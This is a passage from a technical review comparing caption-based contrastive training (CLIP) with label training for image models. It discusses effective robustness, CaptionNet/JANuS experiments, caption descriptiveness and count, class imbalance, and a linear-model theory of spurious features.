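With 2.2 million pictures, the contrastive model leads the label model on the shifted sets by 2.4 points according to the main text, or 1.1 according to the appendix. Part of this lead comes from its higher ImageNet accuracy. Contrastive models trained on random YFCC samples of 2 and 4 million pictures scored 5.4 and 9.0 per cent on the shifted sets. Interpolating between these scores at the label model's ImageNet accuracy gives about 6.9 per cent, only 0.4 points above the label model's 6.5. The gap is clearer in a larger run with 3.9 million pictures and the multi-class rule, where the label model scored 8.0 per cent, about two points below the score expected of a contrastive model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

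The results on LAION and on CC12M, a Google collection of captioned web images, look quite different.

| Source | Pictures | Training | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 13.7 million, unfiltered by matching | Contrastive | 35.1 | 25.7 |
| LAION | 8 million, matched | Labels | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| LAION | 32 million, matched | Labels | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| LAION | 2.6 million, matched | Contrastive | 33.2 | 24.2 |
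| LAION | 2.6 million, matched | Labels | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| CC12M | 9.7 million, unfiltered by matching | Contrastive | 24.5 | 21.4 |
| CC12M | 2.4 million, matched | Contrastive | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| CC12M | 2.4 million, matched | Labels | 21.1 | 17.0 |

The label model with 8 million LAION images is slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the contrastive model with 13.7 million, but scores 2.9 points higher under distribution shift. This advantage comes entirely from drawings and other renditions, where it leads by 6.4 points on ImageNet-R and 6.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. It trails slightly on the other two test sets.

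But this is not a matched comparison. Feuer and colleagues estimate that only about one in five LAION captions contains a match, so the 13.8 million pairs in the subset they call LAION-15M should yield fewer than 3 million labelled pictures. Getting 8 million would take a pool of about 40 million, and getting 32 million about 160 million. The winning label models therefore presumably drew on many more LAION pictures, including more sketches and paintings, and the images alone might explain the gain. When both methods used 2.6 million matched LAION pictures, the contrastive model won.

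When the number of pictures is equal, the only evidence for a reversal is the CC12M pair, where the label model is more accurate on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. This lead is ambiguous, because interpolating between the two contrastive CC12M models gives an expected shifted accuracy of 18.0 per cent at the label model's ImageNet accuracy, one point more than the label model achieved.

### Why the effective robustness ratio misleads

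Feuer and colleagues report one further measure, the effective robustness ratio, which they take from their earlier *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022). It is the average accuracy on the shifted sets divided by accuracy on the reference set:

$$R(f) = \frac{\text{average shifted accuracy of } f}{\text{reference accuracy of } f}.$$

For the matched CC12M models, R is 0.806 with labels and 0.836 with contrastive training. The contrastive model therefore has the better ratio, although its accuracy is lower on every average.

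The ratio does not account for a baseline trend, so it is unreliable for comparing models of different accuracy. Suppose that shifted accuracy follows a straight line $\beta(x) = bx - a$ with $a > 0$, so that it reaches zero before reference accuracy does. Every model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, but its ratio is $b - a/x$, which rises with $x$. The ratio R also rises for the contrastive YFCC models, from 0.454 with 2 million random pictures to 0.471 with 4 million and 0.55 with the full 14.8 million. Only the number of pictures changed, but judged by R the models become more resistant to shift. Feuer and colleagues themselves advise against using the ratio when reference accuracies differ much.

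Changing the number of classes can reverse a ranking. In a follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested two trained ResNet-50s, one from CLIP and one that Facebook had trained on a billion images. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the ratios work out at 0.72 for CLIP and 0.82 for the Facebook model. When the researchers split the classes into ten groups of 100 and averaged the results, without changing either network's weights, CLIP's ratio rose to 0.84 and the Facebook model's fell to 0.80.

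### CaptionNet and JANuS

Most contrastive models that researchers can afford to train are weak on ImageNet, and Feuer and colleagues doubt that trends among weak models extend to strong ones. They therefore built CaptionNet, a group of four datasets for an easier task with 100 ImageNet classes. Every picture has both a caption and a label, so researchers can train on the same pictures with either loss.

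The first part, ImageNet-100, has about 124,000 pictures. It combines pictures from ImageNet-Captions with more than 50,000 new Flickr photographs, which the researchers checked by hand to even out the classes. OpenImages-100 has 135,000 pictures with human labels and restored Flickr text. LAION-100 has 454,000 pictures and YFCC-100 has 375,000, both with labels derived from captions. Each table cell gives accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes, followed by average accuracy on their shifted versions.

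| Training pictures | Contrastive | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 57.4 / 21.7 | 80.1 / 33.3 |
| OpenImages-100 | 28.3 / 13.1 | 57.1 / 27.4 |
| LAION-100 | 40.2 / 24.4 | Learned nothing |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 | 58.3 / 31.7 | 81.1 / 43.8 |
| ImageNet-100, OpenImages-100 and LAION-100 | 53.0 / 29.6 | 82.5 / 46.1 |
| ImageNet-100 and 3.9 million YFCC pictures matched to all 1,000 classes | 69.8 / 32.7 | 55.3 / 17.9 |

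Training with labels did far better than contrastive training on small sets with human labels, but failed on LAION-100 alone. LAION's noisy labels became useful once ImageNet-100 supplied some reliable ones. Adding LAION-100 raised accuracy under distribution shift by 10.5 points with label training and 10.0 with contrastive training, while accuracy on the reference set rose by only about one point with either. This is good evidence for Fang and colleagues' view, since the same images gave nearly the same gain under both losses.

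In the last row, by contrast, the contrastive model gained 11 points under shift from the added YFCC pictures, and the label model lost more than 15. Most of these pictures belonged to classes outside the test, and their labels were noisy. Feuer and colleagues conclude that contrastive training benefits from words for classes that are not in the test. In a further run, they removed every word that was not in a class name or the prompt from the ImageNet-100 captions, and the contrastive model's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 47.6 per cent.

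The source of the labels mattered even when the error rate was the same. Feuer and colleagues labelled ImageNet-100 once by matching and once with a trained CLIP model, and about nine in ten labels were right each time. With training sets of equal size, the classifier trained on CLIP's labels scored 77.8 per cent on the reference classes and 31.8 per cent under shift, compared with 71.4 and 27.2 per cent for the one trained on matched labels. This may be because matching errors are close to random noise, while a CLIP model's mistakes depend on what the pictures show.

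The 2023 follow-up renames the collection JANuS (Joint Annotations and Names Set) and tunes the training settings by systematic search. With this tuning alone, a label-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 scored 87.0 per cent, and 42.4 under shift, nine points more than in the first paper. The earlier label model had learned nothing from caption-derived labels on OpenImages-100, but these labels now gave a usable classifier. So some of the failures in the first paper came from its training settings.

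JANuS also allows a cleaner comparison of loss and labelling. Feuer and colleagues trained both kinds of model on OpenImages-100, first with the human labels, which they put into captions for the contrastive model, and then with the Flickr text.

| Source of class information | Contrastive | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 69.4 / 39.9 | 66.7 / 36.7 |
| Flickr titles, tags and descriptions | 26.0 / 11.8 | 36.9 / 17.9 |

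The contrastive loss does slightly better with human labels and clearly worse with Flickr text, so which loss is better depends on the labelling. But the source of the class information has a much larger effect than the loss. Replacing Flickr text with human labels adds 28 points under shift for the contrastive model and 19 for the label model, while switching the loss changes the result by 3 to 6 points.

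The type of caption had a smaller effect. Captions from the captioning model BLIP, combined with some human descriptions, raised the contrastive model's accuracy on OpenImages-100 in the first paper, but BLIP captions made no difference on ImageNet-100. Grammar seems to contribute nothing. When Feuer and colleagues scrambled the word order of every YFCC caption, ImageNet accuracy was 33.3 per cent and the shifted average was 19.0, compared with 32.4 and 17.8 for the original captions.

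In the follow-up's best-known result, a ResNet-50 trained on labels for only 2.4 million pictures reached 92.7 per cent accuracy on the reference classes and 70.2 per cent under shift. Feuer and colleagues describe this as comparable to CLIP's own ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million pairs. However, the labels came from a larger CLIP model that had been trained on a web-scale collection. The experiment therefore shows that training with cross-entropy loss can pass on CLIP's robustness, but not that 2.4 million pictures and their captions are enough to produce it. A model trained on 1.1 million pictures, with both human and caption-derived labels, reached 59.4 per cent under shift.

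### Matching changes the data as well

One objection to all the web-scale comparisons is that matching filters the images. It discards about 80 per cent of YFCC and LAION and 75 per cent of CC12M, and keeps only pictures that somebody described with the name of an ImageNet class, which are not a random sample. If a label model trained on these pictures differs from a contrastive model trained on the whole collection, the selection may be the cause.

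The contrastive models show that the selection matters. With the same loss and nearly the same number of pictures, contrastive training reached 11.9 per cent on ImageNet with 2 million random YFCC pictures and 16.7 per cent with 2.2 million matched ones. Feuer and colleagues also trained a contrastive model on 10 million YFCC pictures whose captions contained no match, and it still reached 12.7 per cent. In the follow-up, they report that this model scored 33 per cent on the 100 mixed classes but only 3 per cent on 100 dog breeds. A contrastive model can thus learn broad distinctions between things from the discarded captions, which label training cannot use.

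Giving both methods the same matched pictures removes this difference, as the pairs at 2.2 to 3.9 million pictures do, but the contrastive model then loses the pictures that only it can learn from. Comparing the methods on matched pictures is better for isolating the loss, while giving each method everything it can use is better for finding out which makes better use of a web collection. On LAION, a different method won under each design, though the second result is hard to interpret because the label models drew on a larger pool.

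Feuer and colleagues reply that filtering can't explain why YFCC and LAION differ, since matching keeps about a fifth of each. But the labels on the pictures that remain may still differ in quality. LAION's makers used a CLIP model to remove pairs whose text did not fit the image, and YFCC had no such filter, so a class name in a LAION caption is more likely to describe what the picture shows. Feuer and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not test it because neither collection has human labels. If it is right, the two collections differ mainly in label noise, to which the cross-entropy loss is more sensitive.

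### Language as an addition to labels

Language can be used in training an image model without contrastive training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) kept the labelled images and the cross-entropy loss and added a language model with frozen weights, without using captions for individual images.

They tried two designs. In explicit guidance, the language model turns a written description of each class into a vector. For a batch of $N$ pictures, let $S_v$ be the table of cosine similarities between the pictures' feature vectors and $S_l$ the table of similarities between their class descriptions. Training then minimises

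$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. If the descriptions of two classes are similar, the term pushes their pictures' features closer together. The language model is unnecessary once training ends. Implicit guidance uses no text at all. The researchers insert the language model's frozen transformer layers between the image encoder and the classifier, with a small trainable layer on each side to convert between vector sizes.

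They tested both designs in six settings: ordinary accuracy, shifted test sets, spurious features (properties that merely accompany a class in the training data), reliance on texture, adversarial attacks, and learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The models tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A were trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

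| Test | Labels only | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.6 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Skewed-CelebA (faces, with hair colour as a spurious feature) | 61.3 | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds (birds, with background as a spurious feature) | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10 as a sequence of tasks, with replay of old examples | 44.8 | 54.8 | 47.6 |

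Explicit guidance helped most with ordinary accuracy, shifted datasets and sequences of tasks, while implicit guidance helped most with spurious features. Both made the models rely less on texture. Explicit guidance helped against adversarial attacks of every strength, while implicit guidance hurt against weak attacks and helped most against strong ones.

The gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A came with higher accuracy on TinyImageNet. Gowda and colleagues report accuracy but not effective robustness, so it is unclear how much of the improvement exceeds what the higher TinyImageNet accuracy would predict.

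It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from language. In Skewed-CelebA, the model has to tell men from women, and most of the women in the training pictures are blonde while most of the men are not. With only two classes, the descriptions affect the explicit loss only through how similar they are to each other, which is a single number. When Gowda and colleagues deliberately assigned the wrong descriptions, accuracy was still 68.9 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the gain remained. Much of the gain on this test probably comes from pushing pictures of the same class together. The descriptions mattered more on DN4IL, a sequence of tasks covering photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. Accuracy there rose from 24.2 to 27.7 per cent with the right descriptions, but only to 24.8 per cent with the wrong ones.

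For implicit guidance, the researchers shuffled the language model's pretrained weights and repeated the Skewed-CelebA test. Accuracy fell from 75.9 to 70.9 per cent, still above the 61.3 per cent reached by the model trained on labels alone. About two thirds of the gain over that model therefore did not depend on how training on text had arranged the weights.

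## The view that captions help when they are descriptive and plentiful

Most of the experiments so far compared training on captions with training on labels, but Santurkar and colleagues compared it with training on images alone. They trained CLIP and SimCLR on the same images, with captions only for CLIP, and tested which encoder was more useful for new classification tasks. Captions helped on some datasets and hurt on others, depending on how many there were, how well they described the pictures and how much their wording varied.

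### One loss, two kinds of partner

SimCLR and CLIP use the same contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to place an image close to its partner and far from the other candidates in the batch. The partner is an altered copy of the image in SimCLR and the image's caption in CLIP.

The choice of partner for each image determines which differences the encoder learns to ignore. SimCLR pulls the vector for a photograph towards the vector for a mirrored and recoloured copy, so its encoder learns to treat the two as equivalent. CLIP pulls the vectors for two photographs captioned "a dog on a beach" towards the same text vector, whatever the dog's breed or pose. If the caption doesn't mention the dog, training does little to make the encoder represent it.

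To isolate this choice, Santurkar and colleagues trained both methods on the same images with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and tuned the training settings of each. CLIP normally only resizes and crops its images, while SimCLR also mirrors, recolours and blurs them, so they used SimCLR's alterations for both. SimCLR also makes a new altered copy of each image at every pass through the data, whereas CLIP gets the same caption each time, so they trained a second version of CLIP that picks one of several captions at random at each pass.

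Some differences between CLIP and SimCLR remained. CLIP needs a separate text encoder for the caption, while SimCLR uses one image encoder for both images in a pair. SimCLR ends in a small neural network and CLIP in a single linear layer, though OpenAI had found that the choice between them made no difference to CLIP. SimCLR also has twice as many wrong candidates per image, because it uses both copies of every other picture in the batch.

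Transfer accuracy is the average accuracy of linear probes on 12 tasks, which included recognising aircraft models, flowers, pets, textures and scenes.

### Results with carefully written captions

The first dataset was COCO, which contains about 120,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Each photograph has object labels and five captions by paid annotators, who were told to describe only the important parts, avoid proper names and write at least eight words. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

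| Training on COCO | COCO's own objects | Average of 12 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 90.6 | 47.2 |
| SimCLR | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| SimCLR, with another photograph of the same kind of object as partner | 89.3 | 58.7 |
| CLIP, one caption per image | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, five captions sampled per image | 89.8 | 61.3 |

The label model was best on COCO's own objects and worst on the new tasks. With one caption per image, CLIP led SimCLR by 1.5 points on average and scored higher on nine of the 12 tasks. With five captions per image, it led by 5.3 points on average and scored higher on all 12. The margins of error, about 0.2 points, cover only the choice of test images and the fitting of the probes, so two training runs of the same method could differ by more.

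The method in the third row uses no text. It pairs each photograph with an altered copy of a different one that shares at least one object with it, and it outperformed CLIP with a single caption. Part of the benefit of captions therefore seems to come from linking different pictures of the same thing, which labels can also do, though web collections rarely have such labels.

Matching the image alterations mattered more than any of these choices. With its usual resizing and cropping, CLIP's transfer accuracy fell from 57.5 to 44.8 per cent. Santurkar and colleagues report a drop of about 10 points in their main text, but their detailed results show 12.7. With the same light cropping, SimCLR fell from 56.0 to 5.2 per cent, probably because two nearly identical crops are too easy to match. If each method had been run with its usual alterations, CLIP would have scored 44.8 per cent against SimCLR's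 56.0, and captions would have appeared to do harm on the same images where the matched comparison shows that they help.

### How many captions it takes

Few collections have captions like COCO's, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison on two web datasets. One was Conceptual Captions (CC), which has about 3.3 million images. Its makers kept only well-formed captions that mention an object in the picture, and replaced names with general terms, so "Justin Timberlake" became "pop artist". The other was YFCC, which has unfiltered text from Flickr. The table gives transfer accuracy for random samples of each.

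| Images | CC, SimCLR | CC, CLIP | YFCC, SimCLR | YFCC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 2 million | 54.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 63.9 |

On small samples, training with captions produced a worse encoder than training without text. Santurkar and colleagues found this below roughly 50,000 images for COCO, 200,000 for CC and 500,000 for YFCC, although on CC training with captions already gave the better encoder at 200,000. CLIP has to learn what words mean from the captions, and in a small, varied collection many words rarely recur. SimCLR, which trains without text, avoids this problem, but it did not improve with 20 times as many images.

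Santurkar and colleagues conclude from this that a caption can be worth more than "any number of images", which goes further than their evidence. Their largest SimCLR runs used 2 million images and, because computing power was limited, made half as many passes through the data as the smaller runs. Their appendix lists results for two more advanced image-only methods, BYOL and MoCLR, which other researchers had trained on 100 million images for 1,000 passes. Both average 66.1 per cent over the 11 tasks listed, compared with 63.3 for CLIP trained on 2 million YFCC pairs for 100 passes. Images alone can therefore make up for the missing captions, though here it took 50 times as many. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) cites later work by Fan and colleagues in which large image-only encoders matched language-supervised ones in systems that answer questions about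 pictures.

### What the captions describe

CLIP did far worse when trained on 100,000 images from YFCC than on the same number from CC, while SimCLR did about equally well with either. This suggests that the captions caused the gap. Research on language and accessibility distinguishes descriptive captions, which could replace the picture, from complementary ones, which add context. COCO's captions are descriptive, and Flickr's are often complementary. One YFCC caption consists of the Portuguese word for pigeons, a place and a date.

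Santurkar and colleagues estimated how descriptive captions were by using the captioning model BLIP to score how well each caption fit its picture. COCO scored highest, then CC, then YFCC. To reach the same transfer accuracy, CLIP needed about two CC pairs or five YFCC pairs for every COCO pair.

The three datasets also have different images, so the better test is to keep the images and replace the text. Santurkar and colleagues used BLIP to write new captions for 100,000 YFCC images.

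| Training on 100,000 YFCC images | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, no text | 55.5 |
| CLIP, original Flickr text | 34.7 |
| CLIP, one BLIP caption per image | 54.8 |
| CLIP, two BLIP captions sampled per image | 56.9 |
| CLIP, five BLIP captions sampled per image | 58.8 |
| CLIP, ten BLIP captions sampled per image | 59.1 |

Replacing the text while keeping the same images, loss and encoder added 20 points. With one descriptive caption per image, CLIP still only roughly matched SimCLR. It needed several captions per image to do better, and using more than five added little.

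However, BLIP had learned to write captions from a much larger collection of images and text, and some of the 20 points may come from that knowledge. The experiment therefore shows how much good captions help, but not that a small dataset could supply them. Using BLIP both to define descriptiveness and to write the descriptive captions is also somewhat circular.

The text matters less with more data. At 500,000 YFCC images, BLIP captions raised transfer accuracy from 58.8 to 61.8 per cent, a gain of three points instead of 20. Filtering the existing captions, which takes much less compute, achieved about half that gain. Santurkar and colleagues trained a word-based classifier to distinguish COCO captions from YFCC ones, then kept the YFCC pairs whose text was classified as COCO. Training on an equally large set of these pairs gave 60.4 per cent. The filter uses only the text, but it also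 changes which images are in the training set, so better captions may not explain the whole gain.

### How much the wording varies

Two accurate captions of one street scene may use different names for the same vehicle, such as "car" and "duffel van", or mention different parts of the scene. To measure the effect of this variation, Santurkar and colleagues generated captions from COCO's object labels. They controlled whether a caption listed every object or a random selection, and whether each kind of object always had the same name.

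| Captions for COCO images | One per image | Five sampled per image |
|---|---|---|
| All objects, fixed names | 59.2 | not reported |
| Some objects, fixed names | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Some objects, varying names | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Written by people | 57.5 | 61.3 |

A mechanical list of the objects worked better than a single human caption. But five human captions were about two points better than five generated ones, so people do mention useful things that the labels leave out. A single caption contains only some of them, in one person's words. Sampling from several captions probably helps because the encoder has to place the image near all of them, which favours what they have in common over the quirks of any one.

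Most web images have only one caption, so Santurkar and colleagues used GPT-J, an open language model, to write five paraphrases of each caption. On COCO this raised transfer accuracy from 57.5 to 58.9 per cent. By their figures, this 1.4-point gain is a little over a third of the 3.8 points gained from five human captions, though they describe it as more than half. One would expect a smaller gain from paraphrases, since a program that doesn't see the picture can't add anything new about it. Adding more image-caption pairs helped far more than adding captions for the same images.

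### A contrary result with fine-tuning

Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, found the opposite ranking. They trained both methods on 2.7 million images from each of three sources: Shutterstock, Reddit and a Google web collection. They then fitted a linear probe and fine-tuned the whole network on the new task, rather than keeping the encoder frozen. SimCLR generally did better than CLIP, especially with only a few labelled examples per class. With all the labelled examples, the difference was small.

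The datasets were large enough that Santurkar and colleagues' results would lead us to expect CLIP to do better. Entezari and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning explains the disagreement, and it may well contribute, because it lets the network learn features that its original training missed. However, they trained CLIP with its own light image alterations, the same mismatch that had lowered its performance by nearly 13 points on COCO. Until someone repeats the experiment with matched alterations, it provides little evidence about the effect of captions.

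Their other results do support the point about caption quality. When they replaced the Flickr text for ImageNet images with class names in a template, CLIP's transfer accuracy rose sharply. Part of that rise must come from having more images, since all 1.2 million could be given template captions but fewer than half had Flickr text. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), however, compares identical vision transformers trained either to classify images or to produce captions through a frozen language model. For the same amount of computing, captions did not improve accuracy on later tasks, though they changed how the encoder organised its features.

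### Better transfer is not effective robustness

Fang and colleagues found that captions added almost nothing once the images were fixed. Santurkar and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict this, because their study measured transfer, while Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness. In a transfer test, each task has its own categories and labelled training images, and the score is plain accuracy. A test of effective robustness uses the same categories throughout, provides no labelled examples from the shifted set and corrects for ImageNet accuracy.

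Better captions can therefore improve an encoder on almost every task without making it more robust in this sense. If better text raises accuracy on ImageNet, and accuracy on sketches rises only as much as the trend predicts, transfer will probably improve while effective robustness stays at zero. Something similar happened on ImageNet-Captions, where Fang and colleagues raised accuracy by replacing Flickr text with class names but gained no robustness. Santurkar and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that study.

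A small experiment connects the two measures. In *How well do contrastively trained models transfer?*, Shariatnia, Entezari and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the YFCC-15M models from Mu and colleagues and from Fang and colleagues on a few examples per class from three new tasks. SimCLR was more accurate than CLIP, and SLIP, which combines the two losses, was more accurate than both. They then plotted accuracy on each task against accuracy on ImageNet after similar fine-tuning. At a given ImageNet accuracy, models trained on the same source transferred about equally well, while a model trained on a larger version of ImageNet transferred less well. After this correction for accuracy, which is like the one in effective robustness, the training images again explained most of the difference. The agreement is rough, since SimCLR still came out somewhat above the other methods.

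The conditions that Santurkar and colleagues identified weaken one of Fang and colleagues' experiments. ImageNet-Captions has just under half a million images, about the size at which Flickr captions only begin to be useful on YFCC, so the absence of a benefit there is not very surprising. The objection doesn't apply to the YFCC-15M experiment, which was some 30 times larger and still found no advantage in robustness for full captions. Neither study measured the effective robustness of models trained on millions of web images with several descriptive captions each. Xue and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect a benefit from richer captions.

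### Why caption training copes with uneven classes

Web collections contain far more pictures of some things than of others, and label-supervised classifiers tend to neglect the rare ones more than CLIP does. To find out why, Wen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's accuracy on each class and the number of training images in that class. This correlation is zero when the two are unrelated.

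The experiments used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-Captions and on LAIONet, a set of 3.26 million LAION images whose captions match ImageNet classes. The model trained on class labels was kept as similar to CLIP as possible, with the same light cropping, feature and class vectors of length 1, and a learned temperature, but the optimiser, batch size and number of passes through the data differed.

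Richer text explained only part of CLIP's advantage. Even when every caption was just a class name in a template, CLIP's predictions favoured the common classes much less than the label model's did. Wen and colleagues traced this to which classes are in the denominator of the loss at each training step. The label model always includes all 1,000 classes, while CLIP with template captions includes only those in the batch, which is about 600 when the batch has 1,024 images.

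Training pushes a class's vector away from an image whenever the class is in the set but is the wrong answer. In ordinary label training, a class with one picture in every 10,000 has its vector pulled towards that picture and pushed away from the other 9,999. If the set contains only the classes in a batch of 1,024, the rare class is present in about one batch in ten, which removes about 90 per cent of the pushes and none of the pulls. A common class is in nearly every batch, so few of its pushes are removed. Wen and colleagues offer a similar intuition, that a small set of competitors shields a rare class from most of the common ones.

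To test the idea, Wen and colleagues trained label models that considered only a random subset of classes at each step. This reduced the bias towards common classes to about the level of CLIP with templates. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best on ImageNet-Captions. If the idea is right, a larger batch should weaken the effect because it contains more classes, but they report that increasing the batch size made no noticeable difference.

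A more extreme test removed all the training images of some classes. CLIP trained from scratch also failed on these classes, but CLIP with OpenAI's frozen text encoder recognised many of them. A label model whose class vectors came from the same text encoder hardly improved until it also used random subsets of classes, and then it did about as well as CLIP with the frozen encoder. The text encoder supplied sensible vectors for classes the model had never seen, and the changing subsets let the image encoder use them.

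The subsets also help without any text. DINO, the image-only method, compares images using 65,536 learned reference vectors. Using a random quarter of these vectors at each step of training on LAIONet raised its average accuracy on 12 transfer tasks from 56.7 to 60.0 per cent, close to the 60.8 per cent it reached after training on ImageNet.

These results concern robustness to uneven training data, which is separate from effective robustness. Wen and colleagues tested only one natural shift, ImageNetV2, where existing CLIP models again showed a weak link between class size and accuracy. They did not compare the models with a baseline trend. A model that handles rare classes better should gain on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which would move it along the trend rather than above it.

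The finding affects how to interpret comparisons on web images. For example, the caption-derived labels that Fang and colleagues used on YFCC were spread very unevenly across the classes. A model trained on such labels may do worse than CLIP because it handles the imbalance badly, even if the rest of the caption text would not have helped it.

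## The view that contrastive training on rich captions resists spurious features

The transfer experiments show that good captions can improve an encoder, but they don't explain why captions would make it more robust. Xue and colleagues propose an explanation and prove it for a simplified version of CLIP. In their account, contrastive training on detailed captions favours core features, the properties that define a class, over spurious ones, while training on labels does the opposite.

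The main example is a set of cow photographs, nearly all of which show the cow on grass. A model can recognise these pictures by the cow or by the grass, and either rule works on the training data. Only the rule based on the cow works for a photograph of a cow on a beach.

### CLIP with linear encoders

In the model, a picture and its caption express the same list of features, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_l)$. One feature might be how cow-like the animal looks, and another how green the ground is. A fixed matrix turns these features into an image and a second matrix turns them into text, with random noise added to each. Xue and colleagues first assume that the caption mentions everything in the picture.

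They simplify CLIP in two further ways, both of which come from an earlier theoretical paper, *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (2023). The encoders are linear, so each one just multiplies its input by a matrix, $W_I$ for an image $x_i$ and $W_T$ for a caption $t_j$. The similarity score is then $s_{ij} = (W_I x_i) \cdot (W_T t_j)$. The loss also drops the logarithms and exponentials of CLIP's own:

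$$L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_{ii} + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert W_I^\top W_T \rVert^2.$$

Training raises the average score of correct pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs. The last term, with $\rho > 0$, stops the scores from growing without limit.

This loss has an exact solution. The scores depend on the encoders only through the product $M = W_I^\top W_T$, and setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero gives $M = S/\rho$. Here $S$ is the average of $x_i t_i^\top$ over correct pairs minus the average of $x_i t_j^\top$ over mismatched ones, which is the covariance between images and captions. In terms of features, the score between a picture with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is approximately proportional to

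$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} C_{kl}\, z_k\, z'_l,$$

where $C_{kl}$ is the covariance, in the training data, between feature $k$ in images and feature $l$ in captions.

The rest of the argument follows from this lemma. If pictures with grass tend to have captions that mention cows, the grass-cow entry of $C$ is positive, and grass in a new picture raises the picture's score for the text "cow". A cow in the picture also raises that score, through the cow-cow entry. The model's robustness depends on which of the two entries is larger.

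### The cow and the grass: contrast within a class

The cow example has two classes, $y = 1$ for cows and $y = -1$ for some other animal, and two backgrounds, $a = 1$ for grass and $a = -1$ for something else. The core feature $z_{\text{core}}$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{core}}$. The spurious feature $z_{\text{spu}}$ has mean $a$ and a much smaller standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$, because cows vary a lot in appearance and grass varies little. In the training data, $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ close to 1. The test pictures come from the true distribution, where the background is unrelated to the animal.

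The average of $z_{\text{core}}^2$ is $1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and the average of $z_{\text{core}} z_{\text{spu}}$ is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The covariance matrix is therefore

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 & 2p-1 \\ 2p-1 & 1+\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Xue and colleagues assume that the prompt for a class has the average features of that class in the true distribution. Cows appear equally often on both backgrounds there, so the prompt for class $y'$ has the core feature $y'$ and the spurious feature 0. A picture's score for that prompt is

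$$y'\left[(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}\right].$$

Suppose that $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, $p$ is almost 1 and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ is almost 0. The bracket becomes $2z_{\text{core}} + z_{\text{spu}}$, so the animal counts twice as much as the background. For a cow off the grass, $z_{\text{core}} = 1 + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ a standard normal variable, and $z_{\text{spu}} = -1$. The bracket is then $2(1+\varepsilon) - 1 = 1 + 2\varepsilon$, and the model is right whenever $\varepsilon > -0.5$, which has probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69 per cent, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a cow on grass the bracket is $3 + 2\varepsilon$, and the probability is $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93 per cent. Half the test pictures are of each kind, so overall accuracy is 81 per cent. The best possible classifier would ignore the background and score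 $\Phi(1)$, or 84 per cent.

For label training, Xue and colleagues use a theorem from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). With high probability, a label-trained linear classifier is right on at most a third of the pictures where the correlation fails, so its overall accuracy is at most two thirds even if it gets all the others right.

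The classifier does so badly because it can memorise. It has more input dimensions than training pictures, so it can fit every label by using the noise in individual pictures, and gradient descent then settles on the solution with the smallest weights. If the classifier relies on the grass, it has to memorise only the exceptions, which the theorem limits to at most one in every 2,001 training pictures. Relying on the cow takes larger weights, because about 16 per cent of the pictures fall on the wrong side of the boundary and need memorising. The classifier therefore ends up relying on the grass.

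Sagawa and colleagues found the same behaviour in image networks. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blonde hair in CelebA faces, where hair colour correlates with gender, and gave extra weight to the rare groups. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6 per cent on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training picture had error rates above 60 per cent. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

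On test pictures with the same correlation as the training data, the label-trained classifier is more accurate, at 99.4 per cent or more against the contrastive model's 93.3. Under the shift, the classifier loses at least 32 points, while the contrastive model loses 12. Because the contrastive model is less accurate on the reference distribution but more accurate on the shifted one, it is more robust by both of Taori and colleagues' measures. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on the training distribution.

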